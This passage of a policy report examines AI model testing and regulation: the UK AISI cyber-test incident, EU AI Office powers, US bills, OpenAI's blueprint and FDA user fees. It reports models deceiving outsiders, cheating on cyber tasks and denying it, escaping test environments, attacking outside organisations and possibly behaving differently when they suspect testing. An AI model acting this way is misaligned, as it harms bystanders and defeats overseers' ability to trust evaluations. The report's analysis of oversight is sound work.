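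The institute and Anthropic discussed their findings as they went. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. Both published on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count of nine runs out of 43 and calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Each side had a stake in the findings, since the institute had designed the faulty test and Anthropic had trained the model. The institute is giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review, which is a sensible precaution.

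This study did not test safeguards, because the filters were off. The institute tests safeguards separately, as it did with Fable 5 before launch. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but they could still find some way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

### What the tests can miss

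A safety test covers only the dangers its designers thought to include. In a Commons exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds complained that the institute's work before release had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. The institute could not have stopped that release whatever it found, so the example is at least as much a criticism of voluntary testing as of the tests. But a harm of this kind could also go unexamined under the institute's main subjects, which the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence.

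Scores can mislead even on the subjects that testers cover. In July 2026 the institute reported that all five models it had checked for cheating on cyber tasks had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A model that finds the answer by a forbidden method can look more skilled at the intended task than it is. Testers therefore have to check how a model got its answer, and with thousands of long transcripts they need an automated monitor to do this. The monitor may have missed some cheating attempts, so AISI treats its count as a minimum.

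Capability tests are also becoming too easy for new models. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. When a model solves nearly everything in a test, the score gives only a lower limit on its ability. Harder tasks take longer to write and to try out on skilled people for comparison. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls for urgent work on better tools for measuring safety.

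Alignment evaluations, which test what a model will choose to do, are harder still. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that they have to establish whether the model will actually misbehave. If the model can tell when it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

Models increasingly raise the possibility that they are being tested. In work behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute found that a model often considered this possibility. It also found that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Researchers detect a model's suspicion mainly by reading its reasoning, so if that reasoning becomes less informative, a model could suspect a test without leaving any sign.

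### Pass or fail

Evaluation awareness can make a model behave worse or better than it otherwise would. The model may attack because it concludes that the setting is simulated and nobody can get hurt, or it may behave well because it suspects that its conduct is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues saw both effects. Opus 5.5 never attacked in the reconstructed incident, but they think its greater awareness of being tested may be part of the reason. They left GPT-6 Astra out of that part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

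The institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models did better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the possible explanations as improved training and awareness of the test. The disagreement matters to a regulator because customers should also benefit from an improvement due to training, but one due to awareness of the test could disappear once the model is in use.

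Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that it is in a simulation, with good reason, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about real people. Bad behaviour in a test is therefore more informative than good behaviour. In capability tests, success is more informative than failure, because a model that breaks into a practice network by the intended route has shown that it can, while one that fails may only have needed more attempts or better tools.

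A developer whose release was blocked could still dispute the result by pointing out that the examiners had switched off its filters or set a task that looked impossible, and both were true in July. An authority with the power to block releases would have to show that its test was sound as well as that the model failed it.

A pass is best reported with the conditions of the test. The finding on Fable 5, for example, was that thousands of hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak. The government therefore knew how hard people had looked and what they had looked for, but the finding did not rule out the narrow jailbreak that apparently led to the June directive. A certificate marked only "pass" would have given the government less information and probably suggested that the model was safer than the testing had shown.

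### The tester's own containment and liability

Examiners who want to see a model's full ability need strong security, because they hold a more dangerous version of it than most customers ever get. AISI (2026) now accepts that a test environment must prevent harm from the models inside it "regardless of whether they behave as expected". In July the institute had relied partly on the models' good behaviour. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself, so the unsanctioned actions, which began on 25 July, went undetected until general network monitoring picked something up three days later.

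The institute had also had a warning from an earlier cyber test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve. During the test, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but it showed what a persistent agent might do with an internet connection and a task it could not complete.

The institute has since stopped granting internet access by default. It is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. By August it had scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it might have missed. All this takes staff time. Restricting internet access also makes an agent less like a real attacker, so the test may understate what the model can do.

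Private testers have had the same problem. Anthropic found four incidents in evaluations that one outside partner had built. The partner told Claude in the tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

The Record reports that the run of incidents has raised questions about liability and disclosure as well as containment. The British case shows why liability is difficult. The institute opened the internet connection, turned off the filters and wrote the faulty instructions, but Anthropic trained a model that deceived strangers to finish a task. If the maintainer had accepted the code and users had suffered losses, the institute and Anthropic could have blamed each other. The victims would have had no contract with either.

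A testing agreement could settle in advance who compensates outsiders and who has to warn them. In July the institute gave the warnings itself, telling GitHub, which hosted the software project, and contacting other people affected. A law that compelled developers to hand over models without their usual protections would need to settle both questions, since a developer could fairly object to paying for an examiner's mistakes.

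A voluntary tester could also lose its access if it contains models poorly. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 about a month after the institute disclosed the incident, though the restriction to American organisations is a more likely explanation than a loss of confidence. In August the company had said that it looked forward to working with the institute on the incident and called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). But a developer that wanted to keep examiners out could now cite their security record as a reason.

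## The EU AI Office and its legal power to evaluate models

Developers in the European Union, unlike those in the United States and Britain, cannot refuse to let the government evaluate their models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may demand access to a general-purpose AI model in order to evaluate it, and the Commission may fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. A developer can still release a model in Europe without waiting for the office to test it, so the powers do not create a licensing system. The office evaluates a model when the developer's information is inadequate or when the office wants to investigate a serious risk.

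### Which models the rules cover

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties for models on the developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to its guidance, the European Commission can also designate smaller models, for example because of their capabilities, number of users or access to tools. The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based.

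The experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. In a July 2025 statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider updating the threshold and to give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

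Article 55 of the Act, which the same institute reproduces, gives these developers four duties. They must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattack. The developer therefore does the first round of testing, and the office mostly checks the developer's work.

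### From an information request to a recall

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it may use its formal powers if these are not sufficient.

The office's first formal step is to request information, such as test reports or summaries of training data. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls this power the foundation of the system, because without reliable information the office cannot tell whether a developer is meeting its duties.

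*Article 92* of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. Its request for access must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators ask for far more than a customer sees, including the model's source code, its weights and the computers that host it. They may get every level of access that the developer's employees have, and may change the system's state while they test it.

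The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the evaluators do. This helps keep the tests secret, so the developer cannot train a model to pass them. But it also removes one way of noticing that a test has gone wrong, as AISI's test did in July. The regulation requires outside experts to protect confidential information, but it has no rules for containing a model during a test or for compensating bystanders.

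The Commission may appoint those experts from the Scientific Panel, from a standing list or after an open call, and the developer can object in writing. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. Applied strictly, this test would shrink an already small pool of experts. For example, the Commission lists Hjalmar Wijk of METR as a panel member, and METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its investigation of the company.

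If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets the Commission demand that the developer reduce the risk. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer may be able to avoid this by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market even before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary grounds to believe that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage. Some American bills would allow similar emergency orders.

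*Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent. The official text applies the same 3 per cent to withholding information or refusing access, although Christoph gives a cap of 1 per cent for those offences. With a lower cap, a company with a worrying model might find it cheaper to refuse the test.

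Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This is close to the transparent statutory process that Anthropic asked for in June. But the regulation's 21-day reply period does not cover interim orders, so a developer could lose market access before it gets that chance to reply.

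### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

CSIS notes that the AI Act does not require developers to use outside evaluators. That requirement comes from the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the Act. The Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that sign can show that they meet their legal duties by following it, and others have to show this some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Christoph, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not. Companies that have not signed can expect more information requests, and more detailed ones.

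Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They also promise that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" will test it in addition to their own staff, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. The access these evaluators should get can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest protections, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

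A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that similarity depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The exemption for similar models spares developers a new outside evaluation after every small update. But benchmark scores are a weak basis for comparison when strong models have nearly solved the benchmarks.

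The exemption for a failed search could be the larger gap. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so an honest search may well fail. A developer could also cause it to fail by offering too little money or time. While the experts were drafting the Code, the think tank interface proposed allowing this exemption only after a four-week search. A fixed period would be easier to check than "reasonable efforts", but a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could wait four weeks and then claim the exemption.

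### Staff and money

The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, gave these figures in a parliamentary reply before the new powers took effect, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AISI has no law to enforce but has more than twice as many technical staff as the safety unit.

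The Code's lead drafters wanted the safety unit to grow to 100 people. They thought the Commission's hiring rules were a large part of the problem, and pointed to AISI, which recruits in California, hires quickly and pays technical staff much more than is usual in government. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 40 can send questionnaires to dozens of companies, but it could not evaluate all their models as thoroughly as AISI evaluated Mythos 5.

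The Commission can hire outside experts for some of this work, including under the EU's general financial rules. Developers do not seem to contribute, since the implementing regulation sets no fee for an evaluation, even one by outside experts, which leaves the cost with the EU's budget. Under the Code, each signatory has to secure its own evaluators and presumably pays them. The EU therefore funds evaluations in the cases that worry the Commission, but relies for routine outside testing on evaluators who may want more work from the developer.

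### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission began with information requests, which it had sent to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). That is at least twice as many companies as the Code's drafters expected to carry the heaviest duties. Either the Commission is applying those duties more widely than the drafters expected, or it also wrote to developers with lighter duties. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but said the requests left out some developers that had already been in close dialogue with the Commission, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

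In October Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that one security question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. That question is directly relevant to OpenAI, because of the Hugging Face attack, and to Anthropic, because one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

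Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission wanted more detail about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. The Scientific Panel, whose alert could prompt an evaluation, held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

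On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Fines may be a long way off even if the investigations open on time. Christoph cites the example of the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X within months of those rules taking effect, but fined nobody in the first year of its early cases.

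### The dispute over research models

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not cover what they were doing. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted in IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers who doubt the Commission's jurisdiction point out that both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

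Each side has some support in the law. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Code also calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models, and the definition excludes pure research models.

One way to reconcile these provisions is to hold a developer responsible for how it developed any model it puts on the market, and exempt models it never markets. The Commission would then have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI offered it in Europe, than over the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. A company could also keep its most capable model for its own researchers and argue that the office had no right to examine it.

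The timing is less of a problem for the Commission. The attack on Hugging Face came about three weeks before the enforcement powers took effect, but the duties had applied since August 2025, and the Commission has five years from an offence to impose a fine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so the Commission's own view of the exemption will not settle the matter. If the Court sided with the developers, the EU would have to amend the Act to cover models that companies use only internally.

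## Bills and blueprints for government testing before release

Unlike the EU, the United States has no law requiring developers to let officials test their models. Two Senate bills would create that requirement, with the Energy Department doing the testing under one and the NSA under the other. OpenAI has published a plan to have CAISI do the testing, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed dividing the work between government and private testers. Under any of these proposals, a testing office could have more models than its staff can test.

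### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on 29 September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department, which oversees the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, 90 days to set up an evaluation programme.

The bill covers any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, and it applies to anyone who owns or "substantially modifies" such a system for commercial use. A start-up that retrains a large open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it. The Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by resolution, so the threshold would be slow to change.

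Developers must take part in the programme and, on request, give the department the material it needs. This can include a system's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and details of its design and training. The bill has no rules for protecting this material, although anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards.

The department would offer classified tests, including attacks by testers as skilled as serious criminals or foreign spies, and would bring in independent assessors where feasible. It would look for signs of loss of control, deception, use by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. It would also look for significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets". Laboratory tests seem unlikely to measure a model's effect on the labour market.

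Nobody may release a covered system without meeting these duties, and the fine for a violation is at least $1 million a day. The ban covers open-weight releases but not internal deployment, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. The duty to take part begins earlier, once a developer takes steps to start a training run, so the department could ask about a model that is still in training. It is less clear whether the department could have asked about the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack, because the bill covers systems meant for use in commerce and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype.

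Under the bill, a bad test result would not stop a release. The department would send the developer a report on the risks it found and recommend ways to contain them, but a developer that had cooperated with testing could release the model anyway. The government could block only developers that refused to be tested.

The sponsors present the programme as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and update this plan every year. It would also draw up options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The industrial security blog Chemical Facility Security News argues in its *Review* (2025) that the bill is already a "de facto regulatory scheme" because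 developers must supply information or pay a penalty. It expects active regulation to follow, though Congress would have to pass another law for that.

The bill doesn't authorise new money or charge developers a fee, so the department would have to pay for the tests out of its existing budget until Congress acted on any request for more.

### The sponsors' push for a vote

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and the tracking site LegisLetter, in *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In September 2026 the sponsors wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on it, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They cited the recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough."

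The timing was poor because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November election. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Hawley still called for new regulation at a hearing on 30 September, and promoted another bill that would make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, as Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

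Other senators were working on a bill that would have gone further. Negotiators wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, and their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Bills lapse if Congress has not passed them by the end of its term in early January 2027, in which case Hawley and Blumenthal would have to reintroduce theirs.

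### The Warner bill's 21 days

In July 2026 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed having the NSA test frontier models before release. Under his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a developer would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities, and a new board at NIST, with members from government, industry and elsewhere, would work out which capabilities count and how to test for them.

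Warner's bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, test a new model against their own systems before its release. Private participants would pay a subsidised price to use this facility, while other federal agencies would pay the full cost.

The NSA would then give the developer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill does not say what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. A developer that gave access on time could apparently release its model even if testing was unfinished.

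A developer that failed to give access on time would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. It would first get seven days to avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. If it didn't, the fine as worded seems to keep growing until the NSA issues its guidance, so a slow review would cost the developer more. Belmore (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, that a Republican objection had blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate.

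### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is dated 2 June, the same day as Trump's executive order. It proposes that Congress make CAISI permanent and fund it by appropriation. CAISI would also get access to classified computers and the power to hire quickly at competitive salaries. Once it had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release.

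The evaluation would test the model's capabilities and safeguards, then assess how risky the model was in the form customers would use. CAISI could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would make that decision and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. The public would learn more than under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which requires reports only to the developer and Congress.

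Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress would set a deadline for each evaluation, though OpenAI does not suggest a number of days. If CAISI missed the deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants clear rules on when an updated model needs a new evaluation, so that developers can keep releasing improvements in small steps.

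A separate requirement would cover internal deployment. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine the largest developers' most capable internal models, along with their security, their monitoring and their progress in using AI to build better AI. Developers would also hire an outside firm each year for a compliance audit. These arrangements might have caught problems with OpenAI's prototype before July, although a periodic assessment could easily have missed them because of its timing.

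The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, wrote that the document "exceeds expectations a lot" but warned that much depends on the details. Khan (2026), of the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, examined those details clause by clause in a commentary also called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Many of the proposed duties rely on things that do not exist yet, such as an agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's contribution to its own development. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

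This matters because OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Congress could do that quickly, whereas CAISI might need years to build up its testing. Khan warns that the country could lose working state laws, such as California's, before the federal replacement is ready. OpenAI says the federal framework should be in place first, but its blueprint sets no criteria for deciding when CAISI has enough capacity to begin compulsory evaluations. CAISI might never reach that capacity if Congress kept its budget at about $10 million a year.

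### Three models and two test teams

Suppose Calder submits Heron to the government on 1 March, and two rivals submit their models, Lark and Tern, the same day. All three companies want to launch on 31 March. A proper test takes one team 30 days, and the agency has two teams.

Under OpenAI's plan, with a 30-day deadline, the agency could finish testing Heron and Lark. Their developers would publish the findings and could then launch, however bad the findings were. Tern could launch the same day without a test. The agency would presumably skip the model that looked safest, but it would have to choose before testing any of them. If it divided its two teams among all three models to be fair, it would miss all three deadlines.

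Launch dates under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill depend on what it means to "participate" in the programme. If a developer participates by enrolling and supplying what the department asks for, all three companies could launch on 31 March or earlier, because the bill does not require them to wait for results. If participation includes completing a test, Tern would have to wait until a team was free, and its test would end around 30 April. The bill sets no deadline for testing, so a longer queue could delay a model indefinitely. Tern's developer would face at least $30 million in fines for launching 30 days early. Some companies might pay that, since it is less than a third of the estimated cost of training a model at the bill's threshold.

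Under Warner's bill all three could launch after 21 days, before the NSA had finished a single test.

### When the agency misses its deadline

Khan's main objection to OpenAI's deadline rule is that "the regime binds least when capacity is thinnest." CAISI is likely to be busiest when several companies are racing to release new models, and some of those models would then escape testing. The rule also gives companies a reason to lobby against CAISI's budget, since a smaller CAISI would miss more deadlines. Khan accepts that publishing the findings and holding developers liable for harm might be enough for most risks, but neither can undo a catastrophe.

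Khan suggests either funding CAISI to match the number of models it has to test or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. With a 30-day extension, Tern would wait until the end of April, giving the agency time to test it. If the agency still had not finished, the developer could release the model, so the government could not in effect ban a model by delaying its tests. American drug regulators also work to target dates, but a medicine cannot go on sale just because they miss one.

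An extension works well when several models arrive together and a quieter month follows, but it does little for an agency that is always short of staff. If three models arrived every month and the agency could test only two, the backlog would grow by one a month. By the fourth month the extensions would start to run out, and from then on one model in three would again go out untested. The only lasting effect would be that every model took two months instead of one. An agency with a permanent shortage needs more testers, and Khan thinks they would be harder to find than computing power. Running tests takes far less computing than training a model, but the testers could earn much more in industry.

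OpenAI defends its rule partly on grounds of speed. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), Lehane, its head of global affairs, argues that testing must be consistent and repeatable for the people who defend important systems to get the best models quickly. If a government delays a model that is good at finding software flaws, the people who would repair those flaws have to wait for it too. OpenAI also argues in the blueprint that good evaluation needs "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper." Developers could still have outside researchers test a model before CAISI did or at the same time.

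CAISI's growing closeness to the White House gives this argument some force. If CAISI could delay a release indefinitely, a company would struggle to tell whether the cause was a shortage of testers or a political grudge. Khan also considers it legitimate to avoid putting one government censor between a company and its customers, but points out that OpenAI's design removes the only means of blocking a release.

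The objection to a single gatekeeper is a good reason to cap the delay and limit CAISI's power over the final decision, but a much weaker reason to release a model untested. The blueprint already provides for certified private assessors, and Congress could require one of them to test Tern if CAISI had no team free. Khan would rather have the government do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier developers.

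OpenAI's plan does give Tern's developer one reason to get the model tested eventually. It would bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. But a company that sells mostly to the public might accept losing government customers for a few months in order to launch on time.

### Cantwell's division of the work

Cantwell published a six-point framework on 7 October 2026, which does not yet include a bill. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, including open-source ones. Models that have dangerous capabilities, or that might improve themselves in ways that get around safety controls, would receive closer review. The government and third parties would test models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm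 that developers met the standards. Developers could not make their audits easier by promising less, because NIST would write the standards.

A committee aide said that national security experts might, for example, test whether a model can help design a biological or nuclear weapon, while a third party might test whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. This division makes sense because an examiner may need classified knowledge to recognise a useful step towards a bomb, but not to notice that an agent has lied. Cantwell had earlier argued that federal agencies must lead the testing, drawing on the national laboratories and on experts in cybersecurity, biodefence and nuclear security, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*.

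Dividing the tests could also ease the shortage in the example, where the agency has 60 team-days in March and needs 90 to test all three models. If private testers could take over a third of the work on each model, the agency would finish on time. But some risks would fall under both sets of tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their testers' control and also broke into another company's computers, so somebody would have to combine the two sets of results.

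Cantwell's framework leaves out what happens after a bad result. The aide said enforcement would be worked out in negotiations and could include civil or criminal penalties. Because testing would be "continuous", the government would have no single deadline to miss, but a bill would still have to specify whether a developer can release a model before the first round is finished.

The November election improved the framework's prospects. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to Democratic leaders that the party had won Senate seats in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas and could hold as many as 56 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He asked the next majority leader to have a plan for AI regulation on the first day, including support for third-party evaluation. With a Democratic majority, Cantwell could again chair the Commerce Committee, where the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has been since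 its introduction. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even with 56 seats the Democrats would need at least four Republicans, and Trump could still veto a bill that passed.

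## How medicines are approved and how fees fund the review

American drug law, unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, keeps a product that does badly in testing off the market. A company may not sell a new medicine until it has proved to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay for most of the FDA's review, and in return the FDA works to deadlines.

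### From the first trial to the pharmacy

A company first tests a new compound in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people, the company sends the FDA its results and a plan for the trials. It may begin the trials after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Phase 1 looks for a safe dose, often in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 gives early evidence of whether the drug works in patients. Phase 3 usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. The company runs and pays for all these trials. They typically last five to ten years, and about 90 per cent of the drugs that enter them are never approved, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

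The company then applies for approval. Its application can run to 100,000 pages and includes the results of every trial, the drug's chemistry, its intended use and how it is made. FDA staff judge this evidence and may inspect the factory. Cohen and colleagues report that the FDA receives 100 to 150 new applications a year and approves about 60 per cent of them. Factory problems are a leading cause of refusals and delays, even when the clinical evidence is strong, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026).

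An approval covers specific doses for specific conditions and comes with warnings about who should not take the drug. Afterwards the FDA collects reports of harm from manufacturers, doctors and patients. It can add a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, to a drug's label. A drug that proves too dangerous may come off the market, but this is rare. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* puts withdrawals at less than 2 per cent of the drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011.

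In 2007, Congress gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale, including power to require new studies. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, examined 560 drugs and found no significant overall change in how soon the agency first acted on a safety problem, although some kinds of action came earlier, according to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*.

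### The bargain of 1992

When Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, the FDA was taking more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, according to the Chamber of Commerce. Other countries approved 70 per cent of new medicines before the United States did. Drug companies were losing sales while their patents were running out, and patients' groups wanted treatments sooner.

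Under the act, companies pay fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA in return commits to deciding nine out of ten applications by a target date. The target is six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement on existing treatments. For most other drugs it was 12 months at first and has been ten since 1997. Either an approval or a refusal meets the target. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that repeatedly missing targets could cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees.

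### What companies pay

The FDA charges a fee for each application and an annual "program" fee for each approved product. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the current rates:

| Fee | Fiscal year 2026 | Fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application with clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application without clinical data | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual program fee, per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

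Two full application fees would almost equal CAISI's annual allocation. But they are small compared with the cost of getting a drug through the approval process, which the Mercatus Center, a think tank that stresses the costs of regulation, puts at over $1.1 billion.

The application fee is an ordinary user fee, but it supplies only 20 per cent of the money the FDA aims to raise from fees. The other 80 per cent comes from program fees, which are more like a levy because a company owes them every year, whether or not it has anything under review. They give the FDA a steady income even when few applications arrive. The agency pools all the money, so no company pays for its own reviewers.

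In fiscal 2025, fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion that the FDA spent on drug review, or 77 per cent, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The whole programme used 5,153 staff-years of work. The FDA needs this many staff even though companies run the trials, partly because it also oversees research on drugs that are never submitted for approval.

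Many applicants pay nothing. The law exempts most drugs for rare diseases, and a small business can get a waiver for its first application. In fiscal 2025, applicants paid no fee for the equivalent of about 51 full applications and paid for 68. These figures count an application without clinical data as half of one.

The FDA may collect and spend the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's general appropriation at or above its 1997 level, adjusted for inflation, and the agency spends a minimum amount of public money on drug review. In fiscal 2025 that minimum was $288 million, and the FDA spent $399 million. Without these conditions, Congress could cut the appropriation by a dollar for every dollar of fees, and the fees would pay for no extra reviewers.

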